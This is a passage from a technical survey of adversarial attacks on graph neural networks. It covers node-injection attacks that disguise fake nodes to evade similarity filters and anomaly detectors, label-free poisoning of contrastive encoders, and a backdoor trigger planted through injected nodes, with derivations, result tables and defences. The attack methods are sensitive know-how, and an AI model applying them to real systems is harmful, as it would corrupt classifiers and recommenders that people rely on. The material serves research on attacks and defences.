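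A defender can exploit this by removing every edge between nodes whose features differ too much. Chen and colleagues call models that do this, such as GNNGuard, homophily defenders. Under the same assumption about features, they prove that an injection attack converted from added edges now does no more harm than the modification attack it came from, reversing the earlier comparison. This holds if the defender removes every edge whose endpoints are no more similar than the least similar connected pair in the clean graph.

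In the earlier example with two injected neighbours, the original nodes had features $(1,0)$ and the injected ones $(-1,1)$, so their cosine similarity was about −0.71. A defender with a threshold of 0.1, the default in these experiments, would remove both injected nodes' edges. The attacker could get past the filter with features such as $(0.11,1)$, but each injected node would then do less damage. The attacker would need three injected nodes instead of two for a target with one original neighbour, and 24 instead of eleven for a target with twenty.

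### The harmonious objective

The Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO) makes the attacker balance damage against similarity. If $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is the loss that the attacker normally minimises, HAO replaces it with

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\mathrm{atk}}|}\sum_{w\in V_{\mathrm{atk}}}h_w,$$

where $V_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is the set of injected nodes and $\lambda\ge0$ sets the weight of the second term. An injected node now lowers the loss by resembling its neighbours. The features stop drifting when the gain from more damage no longer outweighs the loss of similarity.

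Chen and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict limit because unconstrained optimisation moves the features so far that a strict limit would cut all the injected edges. They searched for $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 8, keeping to values that did not weaken the attack on the surrogate. But the penalty tends to weaken attacks on undefended victims, since it rules out some of the most harmful features.

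### How AGIA alternates between edges and features

TDGIA chooses its edges first, on the assumption that the features will then do as much harm as possible. HAO breaks that assumption, because an edge to a very different node may no longer be worth having once the features have to stay similar. AGIA therefore optimises edges and features in turn:

1. It records the surrogate's predictions on the clean graph, to use in place of labels, and gives the possible injected edges random starting weights.
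2. It gives the injected nodes random features and optimises these by gradient descent on the HAO loss, with the edges fixed.
3. It then fixes the features and optimises the edges. Each possible edge has a weight between 0 and 1, and an extra penalty keeps the total weight of each injected node close to its edge limit $b$.
4. It keeps the $b$ edges with the largest weights for each injected node.

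AGIA repeats the feature and edge steps for a set number of rounds. In practice, the similarity term applies only to the features. Including it in the edge step made the attack less effective. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because edges are discrete.

MetaGIA also uses gradients for both edges and features, but its edge step accounts for how the features would change in response to a new edge. This requires differentiating through the whole feature optimisation, which takes a lot of computation, so MetaGIA uses approximations and adds edges in batches. AGIA avoids this computation by treating the features as fixed while it adjusts the edges.

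ATDGIA is a variant of TDGIA and chooses edges with a formula instead of gradients. It multiplies TDGIA's degree score by $1-p_u$, where $p_u$ is the surrogate's confidence in the target's original class. This gives more weight to targets with low confidence, whereas TDGIA's score rises with confidence. ATDGIA also skips targets whose surrogate prediction has already changed by setting their score to zero.

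### Results with and without the penalty

Chen and colleagues computed these black-box evasion attacks on a three-layer GCN and tested them on 38 supervised victim models and six datasets. The victims included plain GNNs, RobustGCN and several homophily defenders. The defenders included EGuard, which is a faster version of GNNGuard, and RGAT, which ignores neighbours with dissimilar features and weights the rest equally. Many victims also used layer normalisation, an adversarial training method called FLAG, or both.

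On Cora the attacker could inject 60 nodes with up to 20 edges each, and all test nodes were targets. The table gives the victims' accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack on Cora | Best similarity-based defence | Best combined defence | Average of all 38 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.74 | 87.29 | 84.74 |
| TDGIA | 83.44 | 85.72 | 66.86 |
| TDGIA + HAO | 56.95 | 79.45 | 65.22 |
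| MetaGIA | 83.61 | 85.86 | 60.56 |
| MetaGIA + HAO | 49.25 | 76.80 | 58.51 |
| AGIA | 83.44 | 85.78 | 60.10 |
| AGIA + HAO | 47.24 | 75.25 | 53.79 |
| ATDGIA | 83.07 | 85.39 | 61.14 |
| ATDGIA + HAO | 42.18 | 76.87 | 58.13 |

The first column of results shows the homophily defender that did best under each attack, without layer normalisation or adversarial training. The combined defences add these to models that are already robust, or use both on a plain GNN.

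The first column shows the maximum accuracy across models, so the model it represents changes from row to row. RGAT had the best clean accuracy, GNNGuard did best under AGIA, and RGAT did best under AGIA with HAO. The attacks' effects are clearer within a single model. GNNGuard's accuracy was 83.61% without an attack, 83.44% under AGIA and 39.87% under AGIA with HAO. RGAT's accuracy fell from 85.74% to 78.95% and then to 47.24%.

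With HAO, AGIA made the similarity-based defences less accurate than a plain neural network that ignored all the edges, which scored 61.75% on the same test. Combining EGuard with layer normalisation and adversarial training kept accuracy at 75.25%, the best result under this attack.

HAO lowered the average accuracy under AGIA by a further 6.3 points, much less than the 36.2 points for the best similarity-based defence. Against some victims, it made the attack weaker. Under MetaGIA, adversarially trained RobustGCN had 69.4% accuracy without HAO and 76.8% with it. An attacker who knows that the victim doesn't filter by similarity may do better without HAO.

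The targeted experiments used much smaller budgets relative to the graph. On Aminer, the attacker injected 150 nodes with up to 50 edges each to attack 800 targets. Chen and colleagues chose the 200 targets with the highest margins on the surrogate, the 200 with the lowest and 400 at random. The best similarity-based defence scored 62.78% without an attack, 50.50% under AGIA and 35.94% under AGIA with HAO. ATDGIA with HAO lowered it to 22.50%. The injected nodes made up only 0.02% of the graph, but the budget allowed up to 7,500 edges, or more than nine per target, and the average Aminer node has fewer than nine edges before the attack.

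HAO's benefit was less consistent on graphs where connected nodes tend to have different labels. On Chameleon, it helped AGIA lower the accuracy of the best similarity-based defence from 61.89% to 43.98%. On Squirrel, a similar graph, accuracy was 35.66% without HAO and 35.69% with it.

### Detectors that look beyond similarity

Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, argue that resembling its neighbours is not enough to keep an injected node hidden. They tested G-NIA, an attack that trains a neural network to generate injected nodes, on part of a graph of Amazon products. Without defences, the graph neural network misclassified about 99% of targets. But general-purpose anomaly detectors found 98% of the injected nodes, and still found 91% when the attack used HAO. A node can be similar to its neighbours and still have features that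 are unusual for the graph as a whole.

Their method, CANA, is designed to make an injected node's whole surroundings look normal. It trains a discriminator to distinguish injected nodes from genuine ones, using each node together with everything within two hops of it. The attacker and the discriminator train in alternation, as in a generative adversarial network. The attacker minimises its usual loss plus two penalties, one for failing to fool the discriminator and one for making the injected nodes too similar to each other.

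Tao and colleagues tested CANA on supervised GNNs with seven protections: FLAG, GNNGuard and five anomaly detectors that remove suspicious nodes before classification. They ran black-box evasion attacks on a random 20% of the nodes. The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified, averaged over the seven protections, so higher numbers here mean a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Edges per injected node | No attack | G-NIA | G-NIA + HAO | G-NIA + CANA |
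|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 3 | 23.83 | 25.51 | 25.03 | 50.92 |
| Reddit | 7 | 10.25 | 11.67 | 9.67 | 43.06 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 14 | 30.82 | 32.51 | 34.06 | 35.43 |

CANA made a large difference on the first two graphs and a small one on ogbn-arxiv. The attacker injected one node per target, which increased the number of nodes in the graph by 20%, compared with about 2% in the Cora experiments above. A smaller batch of injected nodes might also be harder for the detectors to find, but these experiments don't test that.

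HAO still worked better in some cases against the kind of defence it was designed for. On Reddit, GNNGuard misclassified 52.22% of targets under PGD with HAO and 34.78% under PGD with CANA. With TDGIA as the underlying attack, the figures were 50.47% and 25.84%. The better disguise therefore depends on the defence. Tao and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know what the defender checks should first use 1% of the node budget on an undisguised attack, then switch to CANA if that fails.

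### Searching for features by querying the victim

The attacks described so far need a surrogate, and HAO makes them weaker against undefended models. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both problems in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*. Their attack, QUGIA, repeatedly queries the victim itself and uses the class scores it returns.

QUGIA starts with the test node that has the most neighbours in the test set. It injects a node linked to this target and to some of those neighbours, so that one injected node can affect several test nodes directly. The new node's features start as an exact copy of the target's. QUGIA then moves a fixed number of feature values to the opposite end of the allowed range, queries the victim, and keeps changes that lower the attack loss. It uses the results of earlier queries to select which features to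 try next. Since most features never change, the injected node stays similar to its target without a separate penalty.

Liu and colleagues tested QUGIA on three undefended GNNs (GCN, GAT and APPNP) and three homophily defenders (GNNGuard, EGuard and RGAT), all supervised. The attacker could add 1%, 3% or 5% of the graph's original number of nodes, each with no more edges than the graph's average degree. On the benchmark version of Cora with 5% injected nodes, the average scores were:

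| Attack | Undefended victims | Homophily defenders |
|---|---|---|
| AGIA | 0.860 | 0.987 |
| AGIA + HAO | 0.877 | 0.828 |
| ATDGIA | 0.849 | 0.985 |
| ATDGIA + HAO | 0.875 | 0.819 |
| QUGIA | 0.765 | 0.742 |

Liu and colleagues call these scores accuracy, but some reach 1.000, far above the models' accuracy on clean graphs. The scores are probably fractions of each model's clean accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages Chen and colleagues report.

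QUGIA was the strongest attack in both columns, but it could query the victim. AGIA and ATDGIA had to rely on a surrogate, although Liu and colleagues gave it the same architecture as the victim. A fairer comparison for QUGIA is G2A2C, an earlier reinforcement-learning attack with the same limit on queries per injected node. G2A2C scored 0.897 on the undefended models and 0.904 on the defenders. HAO made AGIA and ATDGIA stronger against homophily defenders and slightly weaker against undefended models, which supports the earlier finding about it.

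### Filtering edges for an encoder trained without labels

None of these three studies attacks a self-supervised encoder. Their defences are still relevant, because checking whether two nodes have similar features doesn't require knowing either node's class. RGAT's filter, for example, gives the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb 1[\mathrm{sim}(x_i,x_j)\ge\tau]}{\sum_{k\in\mathcal N(i)\cup\{i\}}\mathbb 1[\mathrm{sim}(x_i,x_k)\ge\tau]},$$

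where $x_i$ is the raw feature vector of node $i$, $\tau$ is the threshold, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula contains no labels or learned weights. A developer could delete the edges that fail this test and pass the remaining graph to an encoder trained by Deep Graph Infomax, GRACE or GraphMAE. EGuard's filter would take more work to adapt because it compares the vectors inside the network at every layer, but these don't have to come from a model trained with labels either.

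The developer would need to filter the graph before creating any altered copies for training. A filter applied after Deep Graph Infomax has shuffled the features would remove many of the corrupted copy's edges. The encoder could then distinguish the two graphs by the missing edges and might learn little else. In GraphMAE, all masked nodes have the same placeholder features, so a filter applied after masking would treat any two of them as identical. Applying the same filter during training and at test time would also make sense, so that the linear probe learns from the kind of embeddings it will later classify.

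Choosing the threshold without labels is harder. Chen and colleagues used PGD attacks to find a value that worked well on both clean and attacked data, but judging this by accuracy requires labels. Their theorem suggests using the lowest similarity between any two connected nodes in the clean graph instead. On a real graph, a single edge between dissimilar nodes could make this threshold too low to be useful, so a low percentile of the similarities would probably work better. Both options require a graph that the developer knows is clean, because injected edges in a poisoned training graph would affect the threshold too.

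A filter like this should stop injected nodes with carelessly chosen features, whichever objective trained the encoder. It would be much less reliable against HAO, because HAO's similarity term doesn't need labels either, so an attacker could add it to any loss that damages the embeddings. QUGIA might need no adaptation if the deployed system returned class scores, since the attacker could query the encoder and probe together as a single model.

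The combined defences that worked best on Cora would be harder to transfer to a self-supervised encoder. Layer normalisation needs no labels, but FLAG, as used here, trains a classifier on labelled nodes, so it would have to be adapted to the encoder's own training objective. The filter could also remove too many genuine edges on some graphs, as GNNGuard did on Chameleon in Ngo and colleagues' tests.

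## CLGA: poisoning a graph through the contrastive loss

The Contrastive Loss Gradient Attack (CLGA), which appeared in 2022, is a poisoning attack on contrastive encoders that doesn't need labels. Without labels, an attacker can't compute which changes to a graph will cause misclassifications, so CLGA picks the changes that most increase the loss the victim's encoder is trained to minimise. It adds and deletes edges between existing nodes, but injects no nodes and leaves all features unchanged.

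### Poisoning random-walk embeddings

Attacks on unsupervised training losses predate CLGA. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) attacked DeepWalk, which takes random walks through a graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that often appear close together on a walk. DeepWalk uses neither labels nor features, and it learns a vector for each node directly instead of training a GNN.

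The attacker can flip a fixed number of edges, where a flip adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. The loss has to stay high after the victim retrains on the altered graph, so the attacker is maximising something that the victim will then minimise. Retraining for every possible flip would take far too long, and the attacker can't differentiate through randomly sampled walks. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoided both problems with an earlier result, which shows that DeepWalk amounts to factorising a matrix computed from the graph. With $K$-dimensional vectors, the lowest loss the victim can reach is

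$$\Big[\sum_{p=K+1}^{N}\sigma_p^2\Big]^{1/2},$$

where $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of that matrix. The attacker can estimate these from the eigenvalues $\lambda$ that solve $Au=\lambda Du$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. Flipping the edge between $i$ and $j$ changes each eigenvalue by approximately

$$\Delta\lambda\approx\pm\big(2u_iu_j-\lambda(u_i^2+u_j^2)\big),$$

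with a plus sign for an added edge and a minus sign for a deleted one. The attack scores each candidate flip with this formula and makes the highest-scoring ones.

On PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs, adding 6% more edges lowered classification performance by more than 23%. On Cora, deleting 6.3% of the edges lowered DeepWalk's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 5.2%. The same altered graph lowered a supervised GCN's score by 2.3%.

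Bojchevski and Günnemann also tried choosing edge flips by gradient. On Cora, the gradient's predictions correlated only 0.11 with the actual loss, compared with 0.90 for the eigenvalue formula. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an edge's weight, but a flip changes the weight by a whole unit. CLGA also relies on gradients, so it has the same weakness, although the error may be smaller for CLGA's loss.

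### How CLGA chooses an edge

*EdgePruner* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2023) describes CLGA's threat model and procedure. The attacker knows the victim encoder's parameters and can reproduce its training, but has no access to the downstream classifiers or their data. The attacker publishes a poisoned graph, and anyone who trains an encoder on it gets worse embeddings for every later task.

The victim is usually GCA, a successor to GRACE that is less likely to remove the edges and features it scores as important. The attacker first trains its own copy of this encoder on the current graph $A'$. It then draws two random views, with adjacency matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, and computes the contrastive loss $\mathcal L$ between them. It treats every entry of the two matrices as a continuous number and differentiates the loss with respect to each one, which gives a gradient even for pairs of nodes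 that share no edge.

The random removal of edges is not differentiable, which is why CLGA works with the views' matrices instead of differentiating back to the original graph. A single pair of views gives a noisy answer, so the attack adds the two gradients and averages the result over $R$ random draws:

$$G=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_1^{(r)}}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_2^{(r)}}\right).$$

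An absent edge can only change from 0 to 1, and an existing edge only from 1 to 0, so each pair is scored by $(1-2A'_{ij})\,G_{ij}$, which estimates how much flipping it would raise the loss. Suppose one absent edge has a gradient of 0.02 and two existing edges have gradients of −0.03 and 0.05. The attacker's best choice is to delete the edge at −0.03, which should raise the loss by 0.03. Adding the absent edge should raise it by only 0.02, and deleting the edge at 0.05 should lower it.

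CLGA flips the edge with the highest score, retrains the encoder on the modified graph, and repeats until it has used its budget. Retraining matters because the victim will also train on the poisoned graph, and a flip that harms the current encoder may have little effect on one trained with that flip in place. It also makes the attack slow. The Cora example in the released code, *Official implementation of Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation, WWW22*, uses 3,000 training epochs, with a suggestion to reduce this number to save time.

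Peng and Xu (2026), in *Unsupervised graph poisoning via augmentation-free cluster contrast*, argue that random views make the gradients biased as well as noisy, and that averaging over more draws reduces only the noise. Their attack therefore works on the original graph. It clusters the nodes, treats the clusters as pseudo-labels, and looks for edge changes that make each cluster less consistent and move nodes away from their cluster's typical vector. Like CLGA, it changes only edges, and it flips several structurally independent ones at once. Peng and Xu report that it consistently outperforms earlier unsupervised attacks.

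*VGFL-SA* (2025) applies label-free structure attacks to federated learning, where several clients train a model together without sharing their graph data. It uses contrastive learning to choose changes to the clients' local edges.

### Accuracy lost with and without labels

CLGA's code saves three poisoned versions of a graph, with 1%, 5% and 10% of the edges changed. On the usual version of Cora, this is about 54, 271 and 543 edges. The code then trains GCA on the poisoned graph and tests node classification. According to Kato and colleagues' summary of these tests, CLGA did more damage than the random-walk attack and about as much as some attacks that use labels.

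In *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) report a less favourable comparison. They computed CLGA's changes on a self-supervised surrogate, then trained a supervised two-layer GCN on the poisoned graph, with labels for 10% of the nodes. Each attack could flip up to 5% of the edges. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Uses labels | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | Cora ML |
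|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.6 | 73.9 | 95.0 | 85.3 |
| Random flips | no | 82.7 | 73.3 | 91.6 | 84.0 |
| CLGA | no | 81.2 | 72.4 | 88.2 | 84.8 |
| PGD | yes | 83.7 | 73.3 | 83.5 | 85.1 |
| Metattack | yes | 76.9 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Metacon-D | yes | 75.3 | 63.9 | 75.2 | 75.7 |

PGD here changes edges, using cross-entropy as the loss. Metattack differentiates the classification loss through the whole training of a supervised surrogate. Yoon and colleagues propose the Metacon-D attack.

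CLGA lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 2.4 points, a relative drop of 2.9%. Metattack lowered it by 6.7 points, or 8.0%. On Cora ML, a related citation network, CLGA did slightly less damage than random flips, although the difference is within the spread between runs. CLGA uses no labels but still beat PGD, which does use them, on three of the four graphs.

These figures probably understate how much CLGA harms the encoders it was designed to attack, because the victim here was a GCN trained with labels. Metattack's surrogate is the same kind of model, while CLGA's was trained on a different objective. The victim's architecture also mattered. When the victim was a GAT, CLGA lowered accuracy on Cora ML from 85.2% to 82.5% and Metattack lowered it to 79.8%. CLGA did half as much damage as Metattack in that case, compared with almost none against the GCN.

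Kato and colleagues observed that CLGA mainly adds edges, so their defence, EdgePruner, deletes edges whose removal lowers the contrastive loss. Like the homophily defenders, it also checks feature similarity. Across six datasets, EdgePruner improved accuracy by up to 9.6% over a contrastive encoder with no defence. Unless accuracy after pruning was higher than on the clean graph, the poisoning must have lowered that encoder's accuracy by at least as much.

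### The bias that a contrastive surrogate corrects

Yoon and colleagues use a contrastive loss to fix a problem in Metattack. Metattack's surrogate model trains only on labelled nodes, so an edge far from any labelled node has little effect on training, and the attack rarely flips it. Of about 182 edge flips on CiteSeer, an average of 177.5 added or removed an edge between a labelled and an unlabelled node. Only 0.5 involved two unlabelled nodes, even though 90% of the nodes had no training label.

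Metacon adds a contrastive loss on the unlabelled nodes to the surrogate's training:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{sur}}=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ce}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{con}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy on labelled nodes and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the contrastive term. The loss that the attacker tries to raise is still a classification loss, with pseudo-labels for nodes whose labels it lacks. CLGA doesn't have this bias, since its encoder trains on every node.

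The correction improved Metattack by 0.7 to 2.0 points in the table above. Spreading the flips more evenly was not enough by itself. When Yoon and colleagues kept the surrogate fixed instead of differentiating through its training, the attack was less biased but also did less damage. Replacing the contrastive term with one that reconstructs edges made the attack weaker than plain Metattack on CiteSeer, where the victim kept 70.2% accuracy instead of 65.9%. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between predicting edges and classifying nodes. They prove that one version of the contrastive term is an upper bound on the cross-entropy under simplifying assumptions, including balanced classes and a GCN without nonlinear functions.

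That link helps explain why an attack on the contrastive loss can hurt classification. But the link is loose, because a quantity doesn't have to rise when its upper bound does.

### Poisoning contrastive training with new nodes

Some attacks add fabricated nodes to the graph on which a contrastive encoder trains. *PAGCL* (Li, Wang and Li, 2023) combines injected nodes with a poisoned feature matrix and gradients from the contrastive views. It reports better results than comparable attacks, including some that use labels. A patent by an overlapping group, *Unsupervised attack method for graph contrast learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues), describes a similar procedure that inserts nodes, connects them at random, and then changes the adjacency matrix step by step to attack the contrastive loss, much as CLGA does. If those later steps also flip edges between original nodes, the method mixes injection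 with modification, and its results can't show how much damage the new nodes cause on their own.

*Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses injected nodes to plant a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until an input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger is a single fabricated node with particular features. The attacker attaches it to 10% of the nodes in one class before the encoder trains. If the attacker later attaches the same kind of node to any other node, the downstream classifier should assign that other node to the chosen class. The attacker needs no labels for training but must know which nodes belong to the chosen class.

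On Cora with GRACE, 96.2% of the nodes with a trigger ended up in the chosen class, and accuracy on ordinary nodes fell by only 0.2%. The success rate ranged from 73.3% to 100% across five datasets and three self-supervised methods. The attacker could flip up to 30% of the trigger's features, or about 430 of Cora's 1,433, so the trigger was not especially well hidden.

The random views help this attack. When the edge to the trigger survives in only one view, the contrastive loss pulls together the node's vectors with and without the trigger. The encoder learns to give a node with the trigger a vector similar to those of the chosen class. Zhang and colleagues tested this by controlling which edges the views kept. The attack succeeded 81.2% of the time when each trigger edge appeared in only one view, and 100% when it always appeared in both. With no triggers in the training graph, the success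 rate was 7.4%.

Another version leaves the training graph clean and optimises only the features of the node attached at test time. This is a targeted evasion attack by node injection on a contrastive encoder. It needs the encoder's parameters and a few examples from the chosen class. With up to 15% of the features changed, it succeeded between 64.5% and 100% of the time, depending on the dataset and training method.

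Attacks on recommender systems are a related case, since each fake account adds a node to the graph of users and items. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, added fake users to recommenders with and without a contrastive loss. The contrastive recommenders kept their overall accuracy, but fake users could more easily push chosen items into people's recommendations. The researchers attribute this to InfoNCE spreading the vectors of users and items more evenly, which brings unpopular items closer to more users. The contrastive recommenders are not purely self-supervised, because they also train on a recommendation loss that uses people's actual choices.

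### An analysis of injected nodes inside the contrastive loss

None of these experiments separates the ways in which ordinary injected nodes could disturb contrastive training. The three ways described below are inferred from the loss function, not measured.

An injected node shifts its neighbours' vectors in the views. Suppose each view drops each edge with probability 0.3, independently of the other view. An injected edge then survives in both views 49% of the time, in exactly one 42% of the time, and in neither 9% of the time. When it survives in both, the neighbour's two vectors move similarly and still match, so the loss hardly changes. The shift still appears in the final embeddings, because the developer computes them on the full graph, which includes every injected edge.

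When the edge survives in only one view, training pulls the shifted and unshifted vectors together. The result should depend on where the attacker attaches its nodes. If similar injected nodes are spread over many classes, the encoder can lower its loss by learning to ignore their features, which would protect it from the attack. If they are all attached to one class, the encoder can treat them as a sign of that class, as in the backdoor attack. An attacker who spreads its nodes widely to lower overall accuracy may therefore be training the encoder to ignore them.

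Injected nodes also enter the loss as extra negatives. Take a node whose two vectors have similarity 0.9, with ten negatives at similarity 0 and a temperature of 0.5. Using a plain sum in the denominator of InfoNCE, without the factor $1/N$, its loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.9/0.5}}{e^{0.9/0.5}+10e^{0}}=-\log\frac{6.05}{16.05}\approx0.98.$$

The attacker now injects a lookalike, a node whose vector also has similarity 0.9 to this one. The loss becomes

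$$-\log\frac{6.05}{6.05+10+6.05}=-\log\frac{6.05}{22.10}\approx1.30.$$

Training lowers this loss partly by pushing the node away from the lookalike. Each negative pushes with a strength equal to its share of the denominator, divided by the temperature. That strength is 0.55 for the lookalike and 0.09 for each of the others, so the injected lookalike pushes about as hard as six ordinary negatives.

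The effect is much weaker on a real graph. With Cora's 2,707 other nodes as negatives at similarity 0, one lookalike would raise the loss by about 0.002, and twenty by about 0.04. Genuine nodes of the same class are often lookalikes too. Cora has seven classes, so a typical paper already has several hundred others of its own class among its negatives, and GRACE still learns useful embeddings. Injected lookalikes could still matter in small graphs or small training batches, and they could also affect nodes that have no injected neighbour. BGRL and GraphMAE don't use negatives, so they wouldn't be affected.

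Finally, each injected node forms a matching pair of its own, which the encoder has to align like any other. Twenty injected nodes would account for only 0.7% of the pairs on Cora, so this is likely to have little effect on the weights. But the extra pairs can mislead an attacker who maximises the average loss over all nodes. The attack could use part of its budget to make the injected nodes' own vectors mismatch, which raises the average without harming the other nodes.

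CLGA could become an injection attack with a few changes. The attacker would score only pairs that include an injected node, only add edges, and also use the gradient with respect to the injected features, which CLGA doesn't need. The loss the attacker maximises should include only the original nodes.

### Why a higher loss may not lower accuracy

Even with that correction, the contrastive loss is an imperfect guide to downstream accuracy. It penalises an encoder for giving similar vectors to any two different nodes, including nodes of the same class, whereas a linear probe needs only the classes to be separable. An attack that makes nodes of one class harder to tell apart therefore raises the loss, but the probe can still classify them as well as before. For example, an exact copy of a node, attached to the same neighbours, would keep that node's loss higher however long the encoder trained,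 without necessarily pushing the node towards another class.

An attack can also do harm while lowering the contrastive loss. The backdoor trigger is optimised to lower this loss, yet it sends almost every node carrying it to the wrong class. Wang and colleagues' own recommender attack, CLeaR, likewise makes the loss easier to minimise, because spreading the vectors further apart helps promote the chosen items. CLGA would not search for either kind of change because it follows only gradients that raise the loss.

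Of the simple baselines Bojchevski and Günnemann tested, deleting edges between high-degree nodes raised DeepWalk's loss the most but did not damage classification the most. An attacker with a few labels could check for such a mismatch by retraining the encoder on the poisoned graph, fitting a probe and measuring its accuracy. Without labels, the attacker could only test whether the clusters in the embeddings had changed, and would have to hope that the clusters correspond to the classes.

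## PEANUT and GCIA: choosing injected nodes from embeddings

CLGA looks for changes that raise an encoder's training loss. An attacker can instead target the embeddings directly, choosing new nodes that move the existing nodes' vectors as far as possible. In *PEANUT*, Kohli and Sikdar (2026) compute the injected edges from the victim's own outputs. In *Harnessing Unsupervised Insights*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), a different team from QUGIA's, train their own contrastive encoder and use it to design nodes against a victim they can only query. Both are evasion attacks, and neither needs true class labels.

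### How PEANUT turns embeddings into edges

PEANUT's attack is called PEA (Perturbation by Eigenvector Alignment). The attacker sees the victim model's final vector for every node. These vectors are class scores if the victim classifies nodes, or the embeddings just before pooling if it makes one prediction per graph. The attacker has no access to parameters, gradients or training data, trains no surrogate, and queries the victim once.

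The derivation uses a two-layer linearised GCN. Let $S$ be the matrix of GCN edge weights, $\Theta$ the learned weights and $H=X\Theta$, so that the clean output is $Z=S^2H$. Let $B$ hold the weights of the injected edges, with a row for each original node and a column for each injected one. If the original edge weights stay fixed, the original nodes' vectors change by

$$Z'-Z=BB^\top H+SB\,X_{\mathrm{atk}}\Theta.$$

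The second term carries the injected nodes' own features, while the first term is present even if they have none. In the first layer, an injected node collects features from every node it links to, and in the second layer it passes the mixture back to all of them. PEA gives the injected nodes all-zero features by default, which leaves only this relay effect. The attacker then maximises $\|BB^\top H\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared changes in all the vectors, while keeping the sum of squared edge weights $\|B\|_F^2$ at or below $\Delta^2$.

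With $M=BB^\top$ and $\lambda_1$ as the largest eigenvalue of $HH^\top$,

$$\|MH\|_F^2=\mathrm{tr}(M^2HH^\top)\le\lambda_1\,\mathrm{tr}(M^2)\le\lambda_1(\mathrm{tr}\,M)^2\le\lambda_1\Delta^4.$$

The choice $B=\Delta\,u_1v^\top$ reaches this limit, where $u_1$ is the unit eigenvector for $\lambda_1$ and $v$ is any unit vector with one entry per injected node. If all entries of $v$ are equal, the $n$ injected nodes are identical, and each links to original node $i$ with weight $\Delta u_{1,i}/\sqrt n$.

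The attacker can't see $H$, so PEA uses the eigenvector of $ZZ^\top$ instead. Kohli and Sikdar justify this with an inequality, but its last step treats an upper bound on the embedding change as the change itself, which is correct only if $H$ has rank one. The experiments support the substitution better. On Cora and CiteSeer, it moved the embeddings about as far as a version of the attack that used $H$, and on Pubmed it moved them further.

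PEA also picks the sign of $u_1$ that gives more positive entries, then sets negative edge weights to zero because a service could easily block them.

### A budget of many faint edges

The budget limits the total squared weight, not the number of edges. For a node budget of $r$ times the graph's size $N$, Kohli and Sikdar set $\Delta^2=rN\bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the average degree. On Cora, $r=5\%$ gives 135 injected nodes. If $u_1$ were spread evenly, each injected node would link to all 2,708 papers with a weight of about 0.04, adding roughly 365,000 edges to a graph with 5,429 citations. It is unclear whether the experiments followed this formula, because the paper's dataset summary lists the value of $\Delta^2$ as $\Delta$.

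The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a supervised linearised GCN lost. Its clean accuracy was 86.9% on Cora, 73.4% on CiteSeer and 83.0% on Pubmed. "Random" means injected edges with random weights under the same budget.

| Dataset, injected nodes | AGIA | TDGIA | ATDGIA | G2A2C | Random | PEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 1% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cora, 5% | 16.8 | 16.0 | 28.3 | 9.8 | 33.3 | 41.6 |
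| CiteSeer, 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| CiteSeer, 5% | 10.1 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Pubmed, 1% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 13.3 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Pubmed, 5% | 5.4 | 5.5 | 11.4 | 20.1 | 29.4 | 35.5 |

PEA did the most damage on Cora and Pubmed at 5%, but random weights came second on both. Much of PEA's lead over the older attacks therefore seems to come from being allowed low-weight edges to most of the graph, and the eigenvector adds another six to eight points. At 1%, random weights did slightly more damage than PEA on all three graphs.

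Whether an attacker could create such edges depends on the system. On a social network, for example, a user can't create a friendship with a weight of 0.04. Kohli and Sikdar describe a version with whole edges, which keeps only the largest entries for each injected node, but they leave improving it to future work. Traffic forecasting suits the attack better, because its graphs often have weights computed from the distances between sensors. On a network of 325 sensors, PEA at the largest budget raised the mean absolute error from 1.79 to 2.62, while a simple rule that set the weights from node degrees raised it to 2.91. On a network of 1,026 sensors, random weights did more than twice as much damage as PEA.

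The attack also works on models that predict one number for a whole graph, which earlier injection studies largely ignored. Adding five nodes to each molecule raised the prediction error of a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN that sums over neighbours, as follows.

| Molecular dataset | No attack | Random | PEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSolv | 1.113 | 2.277 | 2.145 |
| ESOL | 0.422 | 0.767 | 0.858 |
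| Lipophilicity | 0.629 | 0.786 | 0.861 |
| ZINC | 0.729 | 1.610 | 1.751 |
| AQSOL | 1.545 | 9.681 | 8.243 |

These molecules have between 9 and 27 atoms on average, so five extra nodes are a large addition.

### Why averaging resists the attack

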